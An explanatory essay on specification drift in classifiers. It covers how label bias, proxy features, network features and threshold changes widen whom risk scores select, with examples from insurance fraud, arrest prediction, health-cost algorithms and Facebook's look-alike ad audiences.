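# How optimizing a classifier for accuracy can widen whom it targets

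## How a classifier's target is set and how it can widen

A classifier is a program that uses recorded data to sort cases into categories. When the cases are people, it usually produces a list of names or a score for each name, and an organisation acts on the results. For example, an insurer sends inspectors, a hospital offers extra care, or a police force pays a visit. The stated target is the kind of person the system's owner says it is meant to find, such as a fraudster, a patient in serious need or a militant. The effective target is the kind of person the system actually selects. Specification drift is a growing gap between the two.

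Bad data and careless management can lead a classifier to select people outside its stated target group, and good engineering possibly can too. Designers who want a better test result add data about behaviour, place, family and contacts, and the result often improves. The classifier may then select people who share a religion or neighbourhood with the stated target group, or who only know someone in it. Whether the pursuit of accuracy is to blame in a given case depends on what the designers measure as accuracy.

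### From a stated target to a list of names

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz 2022) explains the procedure with a parole board that wants to release prisoners who will not reoffend. An actuary gathers records on earlier parolees. Their ages, sexes and educations are features, the data about a person that the classifier uses as input. She also needs to know how each case turned out, but no record of reoffending exists, because some offenders escape detection and some convictions are wrong. She instead uses reconviction within five years as the label, which is the recorded outcome for each case.

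A machine-learning algorithm then searches the old cases for patterns that connect features to labels. This step, called training, produces a model that takes a new prisoner's features and returns a prediction. Tschantz's model returns yes or no, but many others return a score, often a probability. The owner of such a model sets a threshold, and the system selects anyone who scores above it.

Designers test a model by setting some labelled cases aside before training, then comparing the trained model's predictions for those cases with the labels. The test doesn't check the predictions directly against the stated target. If the labels are wrong in the same way in both the training and held-out cases, reproducing the error raises the model's score.

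"Accuracy" is used loosely for several measures of a classifier's performance. Strictly, it is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly. Precision is the share of selected people who belong to the target, and sensitivity is the share of the target whom the model selects. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the target whom the model selects. Designers also quote the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen member of the target higher than a randomly chosen outsider. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100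 would leave the AUC unchanged, even if women at extreme risk then fell below the threshold for surgery.

### Why a rare target produces mostly false positives

Take 100,000 people of whom 100 are fraudsters, and a model with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. It selects 80 fraudsters. It also selects 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 people. Precision is 80 out of 5,075, or 1.6 percent. In general, if *p* is the target's share of the population, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

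precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is tiny too.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, did the same calculation for a hypothetical model that is ten times as likely to select a member of the target as an outsider (*s*/*f* = 10). Its precision would be 0.1 percent for suicide within a year in the general population, where the rate is 0.01 percent; 17 percent for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, where the rate is 2 percent; and 66 percent for repeated self-harm in such patients, where the rate is 16 percent. The 53 studies they reviewed had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.93, which many designers would call good, but pooled precision of only 6 to 17 percent.

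The AUC does not reveal this, because its meaning does not depend on how rare the target is, as *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) stresses. Accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of cases classified correctly, is a worse guide. In *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents*, three models reached 95 to 96 percent accuracy with a precision of 23 to 27 percent. Those figures imply that about 2.7 percent of the adolescents had attempted suicide, so a model that selected nobody would have been 97 percent accurate.

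The make-up of the test sample can also make a model look better than it is. Some of the suicide studies compared equal numbers of cases and controls, and in such a sample the hypothetical model above would have a precision of 91 percent. Insurance data have a similar problem. In *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection*, Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues (2025) had labels only for companies that the insurer had investigated. About half of these had committed fraud, but known fraudsters made up less than 0.4 percent of all the companies in the data.

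When the target is rare, then, most people on the list will normally be outsiders, whatever the designers do. The effective target depends heavily on who those outsiders are, which none of the measures above shows.

### Four routes to specification drift

A classifier can drift from its stated target when its label measures something else, when a feature stands in for a group, or when a network feature, based on a person's ties to others, brings in associates. The owner can also cause drift by changing the threshold, the purpose or the scored population after the model is built.

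Labels rarely match the stated target exactly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites graduation as a measure of academic success and hospital readmission as a measure of the quality of care. Systematic error in a label is called label bias. In the best-known case, an American health programme used a model to find the sickest patients, but the model predicted their future medical spending. Black patients had spent less than equally sick white patients, so the model ranked them as less in need.

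Wanting a good test result can push designers towards the wrong label. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in health care and education for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025). One wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found the cardiovascular outcome "quite hard to predict", and replaced it with a measure of kidney function that was more closely related to the biomarkers already in the data. The project was a demonstration of a method, and the data scientist would have worried more about the swap in a clinic. Another dropped any project whose AUC fell below 0.7. The interviewees had no such cut-off for validity, meaning whether the label captured what they cared about. They were more or less strict about it depending on the stakes and the data they had.

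AI assistants do not reliably catch this sort of mistake. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked eleven OpenAI and Anthropic assistants to write prediction code for settings such as child welfare, where an agency wants to know how much danger a child would face if it took no action. The records include children the agency helped, whose outcomes may be better as a result, so a model trained on all the records can rate children who respond to help as safe. One remedy, under suitable assumptions, is to train only on cases without intervention. Given no hint, the six older assistants never produced suitable code for child welfare or health care, while the five newer ones did so in 23 percent of responses for child welfare and 2 percent for health care. With full instructions, the rate was 99 to 100 percent. The mistake in this example narrows the target, because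 it leaves out children who should be flagged, but a bad label can also widen a target.

A feature can also stand in for a group. Designers often leave out protected traits (those covered by discrimination law, such as race or sex), but a model may still be able to reconstruct them from a postcode or shopping history. A feature or set of features that carries information about a protected trait is called a proxy. Tschantz distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Proxy capacity is how well one could recover the trait from the feature, and proxy use means that the model's output depends on the proxy. Capacity is so common that an auditor could find it in nearly any feature, so finding capacity alone proves little about a particular model. United States law has its own definitions.

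A classifier trained for accuracy uses whatever features correlate with the label. If one group has the label more often, justifiably or not, features that reveal group membership improve the test result. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how this combines with label bias. They trained a second classifier to predict the protected trait from the other features, and used its AUC to measure how strongly those features act as proxies. Then they corrupted the disadvantaged group's training labels and tested the resulting models on clean data. In an income dataset, the features predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93. Relabelling every high-earning woman in the training data as a low earner raised the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women whom the model correctly identified from 8 percentage points to 55. In an employment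 dataset, where the features predicted ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.68, the same treatment raised the gap from 5 points to 9. This is probably because strong proxies let the model confine the errors to the group whose labels are wrong, while with weak proxies the errors spread across everyone.

Network features rest on homophily, the tendency of connected people to resemble each other. In *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020), Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues linked a few million insurance claims to the policyholders, brokers, experts and garages involved in them. Their algorithm gives each party a weighted sum of its claims' scores, then gives each claim a weighted sum of its parties' scores, plus a fixed amount if the claim is a known fraud. It repeats these steps until the scores settle, so claims close to known fraud in the network get high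 scores. Another feature records whether any party to the claim also appears in a known fraudulent one, which the insurer already used as a rule for flagging claims.

These features improved detection as the test measured it, and the homophily behind them is real but slight in absolute terms. On average, 0.27 percent of the claims that shared a party with a known fraud were known frauds themselves, compared with 0.15 percent of those that shared a party with a claim investigators had cleared. One garage in the network had handled 501 claims, six of them labelled as fraudulent, which is enough to set the yes-or-no entry to "yes" for all 501. Nobody knows how many of the others were fraudulent, because inspectors formally investigate fewer than one claim in a hundred.

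Engineers can reasonably argue for adding data about connections because it can improve a classifier's performance. But performance here means agreement with the labels, and a gain doesn't show whom the classifier will newly flag. Vandervorst and colleagues built a model that could use or ignore the features of neighbouring companies and administrators, and they state that "the graph structure can only help performance". Their AUC for companies rose from 0.77 to 0.79. The gain was larger for administrators, about whom the insurer knew only an age category and a gender, so judgements about them rested largely on their connections.

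Changing the threshold, purpose or population can alter a classifier's effective target without changing the model. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from different countries put the sensible threshold for advanced surgery anywhere from 5 to 40 percent. At 40 percent a surgeon accepts up to three unnecessary operations for every two needed ones, and at 5 percent up to nineteen for every one. The purpose changes if, for example, a score that an agency built for offering help is used to choose whom to investigate. As for population, one data scientist in Guerdan and colleagues' study had a model that predicted the results of coeliac tests well, but then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic meant to score every patient. The team found no remedy and abandoned the project.

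Trying to improve accuracy can lead developers to choose a particular label, use proxies or add network features, since each can raise the test result. It does not explain why they would lower the threshold, which leaves the AUC unchanged and usually reduces precision. Owners also have other reasons for applying a classifier to a new purpose or population.

### An invented example

Suppose an agency is looking for the 1,000 members of a secret group within a large population. The members have 4,000 contacts outside the group, such as relatives, neighbours and customers. The agency's records wrongly label 1,000 of these contacts as members. Designers build two models that each select 2,000 people. Model A uses only data on behaviour, while Model B also uses data on who is in touch with whom.

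| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Members selected | 500 | 550 |
| Contacts selected | 100 | 1,400 |
| Of these contacts, wrongly labelled as members | 25 | 350 |
| Others selected | 1,400 | 50 |
| Measured precision | 26% | 45% |
| True precision | 25% | 27.5% |
| Contacts as a share of the non-members selected | 7% | 97% |

The designers see only the measured precision, which counts mislabelled contacts as successes. By that measure Model B is much better, with 900 hits to Model A's 525. But only 50 of the 375 additional hits are members. The other 325 are contacts whom the records mislabel as members, an error the model has learned to reproduce. A contact's chance of selection has risen from 2.5 percent under Model A to 35 percent under Model B, so in practice the model now detects people who know members.

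Even with correct records, the designers would still prefer Model B. It would raise precision from 25 to 27.5 percent, finding 50 more members and reducing the number of innocent people flagged from 1,500 to 1,450. For some purposes, that improvement may be enough to justify the choice. But Model B's false positives fall almost entirely on one small group of people because of whom they know, whereas Model A's were spread thinly across a large population.

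### Evidence in a real system

The example proves only that the mechanism is possible. A real list full of relatives and neighbours would not prove that the mechanism had produced it, since a bad label or a lowered threshold could produce the same list. A rise in AUC from 0.77 to 0.79 would not prove the mechanism was at work either, since the rise could come from catching more fraudsters or from matching more of the errors in the labels.

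An evaluator can check for widening by training the model with and without the added features, keeping the label, the scored population and the number of people selected the same, and comparing who is selected each time. Ideally, the evaluator also has a measure of the stated target that is independent of the label.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compared two models for the health programme, using synthetic patient records that imitate the real ones. Both models predicted future spending. The simple one used 128 features describing current health, and the fuller one used 150, including past spending and demographic data. They checked which of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, a more direct sign of need. At every programme size, the fuller model enrolled fewer high-need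 patients and fewer Black patients. It favoured people likely to be expensive, who were disproportionately white. They also prove that, under certain conditions, adding a feature improves predictions of the label but worsens predictions of the true outcome.

An auditor can also run the comparison in reverse, by removing features. Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the protected trait one at a time, retraining the model after each removal, and the harm from wrong labels shrank as the proxies weakened. To test whether a finished model uses a proxy, an auditor can change the suspect feature, hold the other inputs fixed and see whether the output changes. All of these tests require access to the model and the data behind it. Without an independent measure of the stated target, the comparison can still show that added features moved the list towards contacts or towards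 a protected group, but not whether the list became better or worse at finding the people it was for.

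## Predicting arrests in order to find offenders

Courts and police forces rarely have an independent measure of who offends. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has the same problem as the parole board described earlier, because many crimes never lead to an arrest. Over 60 percent of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools for such decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Police lists, such as Chicago's scores for gun violence, have also relied on arrest records.

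Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when adding data to a model can hurt. Many designers assume that more data can only help. They reason that a feature that carries information will improve the predictions, and that training will give no weight to one that carries none. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko, a member of the group, summed up this attitude as "It can't hurt, right?" in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024). The group's main example is a model that predicts arrests in order to find offenders.

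### Two people with two arrests each

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two districts have 10,000 residents each. In both, residents' yearly offence rates follow the same gamma distribution, with shape 2 and rate 0.5, which has a mean of four offences a year and a long tail of frequent offenders. The districts differ only in policing. An offence leads to an arrest with probability 0.2 in the lightly policed district and 0.4 in the heavily policed one. A person's arrests in a year follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean equal to the person's offence rate times the probability of arrest.

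For someone with *k* arrests this year in a district with detection rate *d*, the expected number of offences next year is

(2 + *k*) / (0.5 + *d*).

Multiplying by *d* gives the expected number of arrests.

| District | Arrests this year | Expected offences next year | Expected arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly policed | 2 | 5.71 | 1.14 |
| Heavily policed | 2 | 4.44 | 1.78 |
| Heavily policed | 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 |

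Of the two people with two arrests, the one in the lightly policed district has probably offended more, because the police there catch only one in five offences. A model that predicts arrests using both the arrest count and the district ranks the other person higher, with a score of 1.78 against 1.14. This order is correct for arrests but reversed for offences. A model that uses only the arrest count gives both people the same score, about 1.5, which hides the difference in offending but does not reverse it.

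Suppose the police want a list of about 6,150 names. The model that doesn't use district selects everyone with at least two arrests: 1,983 people from the lightly policed district and 4,170 from the other. The model that uses district drops the 1,249 people in the lightly policed district who have exactly two arrests and replaces them with people in the heavily policed district who have one. The heavily policed district's share of the list rises from 68 to 88 percent. Over the next year, the people on the new list will have about 240 more arrests than those on the old one, so the test result improves. But they will commit about 3,000 fewer offences, because the model now selects people more for living where the police are and less for offending.

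Leaving out the district doesn't make the first list fair, because 68 percent of its names still come from a district whose residents offend no more than anyone else. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives a similar effect for pretrial scores that count prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates. In its model, two groups are equally likely to commit violence, but members of the over-policed group collect more of these markers even when they are not violent. A fixed cut-off then produces more false alarms and lower precision in that group.

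### The theorem and its corollary

Let *Y* be the true outcome, such as offending, and *Y′* the label, such as arrest. Let *X* be the features a model already has and *Z* the feature a designer is thinking of adding. The simple model's prediction, *S*, is the average label among people with the same *X*. The complex model's prediction, *C*, is the average label among people with the same *X* and *Z*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that

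E[(*C* − *Y*)²] − E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = {E[Var(*Y′* | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y′* | *X*, *Z*)]} − 2E[Cov(*C*, *Y* | *X*)],

where E is an average over everyone, and Var and Cov are a variance and a covariance among people who share the features after the bar. The left side is the complex model's extra squared error on the true outcome. The part in curly brackets is the improvement on the label from adding *Z*, which is never negative. The last term measures whether the complex model's predictions rise and fall with the true outcome among people who look alike on *X*. If they move in opposite directions on average, the right side is positive, and the simple model is better at predicting the truth.

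To prove this, let *D* = *C* − *S* be the adjustment the complex model makes because it knows *Z*. Among people with the same *X*, these adjustments average zero. Expanding the squares then leaves E[*D*²] − 2E[*DY*], where E[*D*²] is the part in curly brackets. The first term adds to the error, and the second reduces it only if the adjustments are positively correlated with the truth. When the label is the truth, the second term is exactly twice the first, so adding a feature cannot increase the error. When the adjustments are unrelated to the truth, the second term is zero and the error rises by E[*D*²].

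The corollary turns this into a rule about a single feature, *Z*, that enters the complex model linearly. The designer should leave *Z* out if, given the other features, it correlates with the label but either has no correlation with the true outcome or correlates with it in the opposite direction.

The rule misses some harmful features. In the linear case, the theorem implies that *Z* helps only if its covariance with the truth has the same sign as its covariance with the label and is more than half as large. A feature whose two covariances have the same sign can therefore still be harmful, because training on the label gives it too much weight.

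Past arrests explain why a neighbourhood might correlate with arrests and offences in opposite directions. They depend on both conduct and policing, which makes them what statisticians call a collider. Even if conduct and policing are unrelated across a city, they are negatively related among people with the same number of arrests, because someone under lighter policing must usually have offended more to reach that number. The argument depends on detection varying from place to place, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that found such variation. In Seattle, the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. In the other study, researchers measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after they adjusted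 for how much people sped.

The same authors built a model of this process in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing and conduct each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, conduct persists over time with the same strength, and β is the neighbourhood's effect on conduct. When β is zero, their formulas give the neighbourhood a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future conduct, among people with equal past arrests. The covariance with conduct turns positive once β passes about 0.09, and the opposite-signs rule then no longer applies. Yet the simple model, which leaves out the neighbourhood, keeps the lower squared error on conduct until β reaches about 0.38. Squared error partly reflects the different scales of arrests and conduct, but the simple model's scores also correlate better with conduct until β is about 0.28. In this model at least, leaving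 out the neighbourhood predicts conduct better over a much wider range of β than the rule suggests.

### Real arrests, simulated offending

The first of the paper's two studies uses 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019, all of people recorded as Black or non-Hispanic white. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained both models on real rearrests. The simple model used age and the number of previous arrests. The complex one also used whether the latest arrest was in a "high policing" area, a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

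Nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, so the authors simulated the offending. They gave each person a probability of committing a future offence equal to

logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (previous arrests)/2 + ρ*Z*),

where logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *Z* is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise. They took the fixed numbers roughly from a regression of real rearrests on age and past arrests, and varied ρ from −2 to 2. For a 30-year-old with two previous arrests outside the high-policing areas, the formula gives a probability of 43 percent. For the same person inside one, it gives 21 percent if ρ is −1 and 67 percent if ρ is 1.

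The simple model had the higher AUC for simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the complex model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. This is a useful check that the theorem's pattern holds with a yes-or-no outcome, real arrest records and a different measure of performance. It is not evidence about crime in the county, because the authors chose ρ. A reader who believes that people in heavily policed districts offend much more than their arrest records suggest will draw the opposite conclusion about the neighbourhood feature, and the data cannot show whether that belief is correct.

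### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The health programme that scored patients by their predicted future spending is a better test, because hospitals record illness as well as cost. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the programme's scores, the data behind them and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The developer had not used race as a feature.

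The model looked fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, and among the top 5 percent the averages were $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. But at the 97th percentile, where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest that barriers to care and the way doctors treat Black patients account for the difference. They also simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

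Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on different labels, again without using race. With total cost as the label, 14.1 percent of the patients in the top 3 percent of scores were Black. The share was 21.0 percent with avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent with active chronic conditions. The choice of label made much less difference to the usual measures of performance. The patients scored highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5 percent of all spending, compared with 12.1 percent for those scored highest by the chronic-conditions model. The developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 percent.

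In those experiments, the label caused the bias without any added feature. In their second study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept spending as the label and found, as described earlier, that 22 extra features, covering past spending, age, sex and race, made the list worse. Because they removed all 22 together, the result does not show which ones were responsible, though past spending is an obvious candidate because it predicts future spending better than future illness.

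The synthetic patient records in that study roughly reproduce the statistical relationships in the hospital's data, so the authors did not have to choose how need relates to cost, the way they had to with offending. Their measure of need has a weakness, because it relies on diagnoses and a patient must see a doctor to get one. If Black patients get fewer diagnoses for the same illnesses, the comparison probably understates the damage.

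### The case for using every available feature

The conventional advice holds when the errors in the label are random. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove this, in Proposition 1 of their supplement. If the label equals the true outcome plus an error that is independent of all the features, adding features improves predictions of both the truth and the label, or leaves them unchanged. No feature can help a model predict such an error, so the error shifts the predictions by the same constant with or without the added features.

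Missed offences need not cause trouble either, if the police miss the same share everywhere. Suppose they caught one offence in five in every neighbourhood. Each person's predicted arrests would be a fifth of their predicted offences, so both predictions would rank people in the same order. A designer could then safely add neighbourhood as an input, and it would help if it carried information about conduct. The trouble in the two-district example comes from the difference between 0.2 and 0.4, not from the number of offences the police miss.

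The economist Charles Manski defends using all predictive features in medicine, including race, in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). He argues that anyone who wants to drop race should explain why the social benefit outweighs the harm to patients from worse predictions. He draws on the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* by Obermeyer and others, who accept race and postcode as features when a model predicts its ideal target. If the target is a biased substitute, they write, the model will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include". That is true, but the amount of bias can still depend on the features, as the comparison of the two spending models shows.

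A more recent study, *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024), supports Manski's position for cases where the label is reliable. It predicted colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults, taking the outcome from cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys. The unreliable data were in a feature, family history of the disease, which Black participants were less likely to report even though they had higher rates of the disease. A reported family history was associated with 74 percent higher odds of cancer for white participants and made no detectable difference for Black participants. Adding race let the model weight family history differently for each group. Without race, the model had underestimated the risk for Black participants. Adding it raised the AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613, but raised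 their share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66 to 74 percent.

Race helped in that study because it indicated how much weight the model should give a family history. The district could do the same for an arrest record. If the designers of the two-district model had offences as their label, the model would learn that two arrests are stronger evidence of offending where there are fewer police, and including the district would improve the list. With arrests as the label, the model adjusts for the district in the wrong direction, and removing the district is a second-best remedy. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not improve predictions when the label is biased.

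### Finding the sign of an unseen correlation

The corollary depends on the neighbourhood's correlations with arrests and with offending. A designer can calculate the first from the data but not the second, because most offending goes unrecorded.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for a small group if measuring it for everyone costs too much. That sample may be large enough to compare two models even if it is too small to train one. If even that is impossible, they suggest simulating the outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and being wary of features with no direct bearing on the risk.

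A simulation is more useful when it gives a break-even point. In the two-district example, the complex model ranks the two people correctly only if residents of the heavily policed district average more than 6.7 offences a year, compared with four in the other district, assuming the shape of the distribution stays the same. A designer who doesn't know the exact difference may still be able to judge whether two-thirds more offending is believable.

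Additional measurements can help if policing doesn't affect them. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which an analyst can use such measurements to recover the true outcome and estimate the bias in the recorded one. The central assumption is that the measurements depend only on what the analyst wants to know, not on the source of the bias. A confidential survey about offending might qualify if people in both districts answered equally honestly. Convictions would not qualify, because they begin with arrests.

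Another option is to predict something the records capture better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats studies of outcomes such as failure to appear in court as more reliable, because those outcomes depend less on police resources than rearrest does. This solves the measurement problem by changing the stated target, which a court worried about violence may not accept. In medicine, where several labels are often available, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a metric for choosing among them before deployment. Black and white patients in the high-risk group differed by 0.47 on this metric when total cost defined the group, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when chronic conditions defined it.

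Much of the argument about criminal justice concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the kitchen-sink paper in arguing that rearrest is a distorted measure of COMPAS's accuracy. If so, a fairness rule that lowers accuracy on rearrest may reduce public safety less than it appears to, or not at all. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that it is true of COMPAS, because the size of any gap depends on the same unseen correlations. The features also matter. In the COMPAS data, which contain only weak proxies, the corrupted labels that Ceccon and colleagues used did not significantly change the gap between groups.

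*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test that needs no data on offending. It checks whether a score predicts something it should not be measuring, such as being under 25, at least as well as it predicts rearrest. A score that failed on age would look more like a detector of young people than of future offenders. Passing wouldn't rule out that the score detects heavy policing, because the test uses rearrest as the legitimate outcome, a choice the paper calls debatable.

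The most direct extension of the theorem is *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which shares an author with the original paper. Isley, Gaebler and Goel point out that the original paper gave no method for choosing which features to remove, and they suggest starting with a list of what experts consider relevant. If the list includes everything that determines the true outcome, no other feature is correlated with that outcome once the model has the list, so by the theorem, those features should be left out. The designer no longer has to guess the sign of each feature's correlation with the true outcome, but does have to trust that the list is complete.

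The researchers tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the real admissions scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth, then created biased labels by adding up to 2.5 points on average to men's scores and subtracting as much from women's. One model used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, another used 396 criteria that the researchers had drawn up with admissions staff, and a third used both. The two models with embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the criteria-only model did, but predicted the original scores worse. At the largest bias, the embeddings-only model admitted almost no women. The embeddings predicted an applicant's gender with an AUC of 0.996, and 0.81 after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs, compared with 0.62 for the criteria.

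The test favours the method, because the staff who helped to write the criteria belong to the office that produced the "true" scores. The method also works less well when the bias depends on a listed criterion. When Isley and colleagues simulated labels that unfairly rewarded degrees in economics, business and engineering, all of which the criteria recorded, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew. An expert list for predicting crime would almost certainly include past arrests, so it would have the same problem.

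## Facebook's look-alike ad audiences with and without sensitive data

Isley and colleagues removed the obvious signs of applicants' gender, but the embeddings still revealed it. In 2019 Facebook made a similar change to a commercial advertising tool that was already in use. It built a second version that ignored age, gender and several other inputs, and kept the original for most kinds of ads. For a time, anyone with an advertising account could give both versions the same list of people and compare the results.

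### A list that defines the target

The original tool, Lookalike Audiences, finds users who resemble a group of people called the source audience. The advertiser can upload its customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to user accounts. Facebook can also compile the source audience from people who have visited the advertiser's website, installed its app or responded to its posts. An algorithm then identifies what these people have in common and selects the users most like them. The advertiser chooses a country and an audience size, from 1 to 10 percent of the users there. In the United States, the smallest audience is about 2.3 million people, regardless of the size of the source audience.

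The list serves as the label, since a user is either on it or not. The advertiser's stated target is usually different, such as people who would do a job well, while the list includes only people who have done the job so far. If most of them are men, being male is part of what they have in common. A Facebook executive told investors in 2014 that the tool looked for people who shared current customers' age, demographics, likes and interests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2022).

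American law forbids discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing ads from protected groups. Facebook settled that case and several related ones a year later. It agreed to replace Lookalike Audiences with a tool called Special Ad Audiences for housing, job and credit ads. The new tool worked the same way for advertisers, but its algorithm did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views or postcode.

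### Testing for gender and age

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, built their source lists from public voter records, so they knew who was on each one. To test for gender, they drew seven lists of 10,000 New York voters in which men made up 0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 percent. They used each tool to build one audience from every list, always at the smallest size available for the United States. They ran an ad to these audiences between October and December 2019, and Facebook's reports to advertisers gave the gender and age of the people the ad reached.

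The ad was a neutral one for Google's search page. A job ad would have been more realistic, but Facebook automatically detects job ads and would not have let the researchers use the original tool for one.

With the all-male list, the ad's audience was over 99 percent male using the original tool and over 95 percent male using the new one. With the all-female list, the audience was 96 to 97 percent female using the original tool and 91 percent female using the new one. For some of the mixed lists, the difference between the tools was not statistically significant. The researchers also made six lists, each from a single age group, and both tools found people of similar ages to those on the list. The tools differed most for the over-65s, where the new tool's audience was about six years younger on average.

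With the new tool, men's share of the audience for the all-female list rose from 3 or 4 percent to about 9 percent. That was still far below the roughly 50 percent expected if selection were unrelated to gender.

These figures describe who saw the ad, which also depends on how Facebook distributes ads within an audience. For instance, the evenly split list with the original tool led to an audience that was about 70 percent male. Both tools' ads went through the same distribution system, so that system should have little effect on the comparison.

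Sapiezynski and colleagues also simulated an employer looking for applicants like its current staff, using Facebook as the employer. They generated 12 million email addresses, covering every combination of two to five letters at the company's domain, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to accounts. For comparison, they made a list of the same size from random American phone numbers. They built a Special Ad audience from each list and showed both audiences the same job ad. Men made up 88 percent of the people reached through the employee list and 54 percent of those reached through the random list. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 percent of the people reached through the employee list and 15 percent of those reached through the random list.

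According to Facebook, 63 percent of its employees were men, so the tool seems to have exaggerated the imbalance in the list. This can happen when a system ranks everyone by their resemblance to the people on a list and keeps only the top 1 percent, because a trait common on the list can become almost universal among the closest matches. But this was one employer and one ad, and employees with very short email addresses may not be typical of the workforce.

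### Testing for race

Facebook did not ask users their race or report it to advertisers, so the researchers inferred it using voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register. They drew a source list of 10,000 Black voters and another of 10,000 white voters, then made a separate reference list of 900,000 voters of each race.

Facebook's planning page estimates how many people an ad could reach in a day, and it lets advertisers exclude one audience from another. In one example, an ad could reach 81,000 people on the white reference list and 397,000 in a Lookalike audience. Excluding the white reference list from the Lookalike audience reduced the latter's reach to 360,000. The 37,000 people removed must have been in both audiences, so the Lookalike audience contained about 46 percent of the white reference voters whom Facebook could reach.

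The Lookalike audience built from a list of Black voters contained 61.0 percent of the Black reference voters and 16.0 percent of the white ones. The Special Ad audience contained 62.3 and 12.3 percent. For the list of white voters, the Lookalike audience contained 42.0 percent of the white reference voters and 16.9 percent of the Black ones, compared with 35.8 and 10.4 percent for the Special Ad audience. In both cases, the Special Ad audience included fewer people of the other race. The researchers repeated the test with different random lists to see if this was chance. The tools did not differ significantly with lists of white voters. With lists of Black voters, the Special Ad audiences were more skewed, and the difference was small but significant.

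The new tool evidently still favoured people in North Carolina, even though it did not use their postcodes. If the tools had selected people regardless of where they lived, an audience of 1 percent of American users would have included about 1 percent of the reference voters of either race, but the smallest overlap was ten times that. The new tool may have used other location data or information about people's friends.

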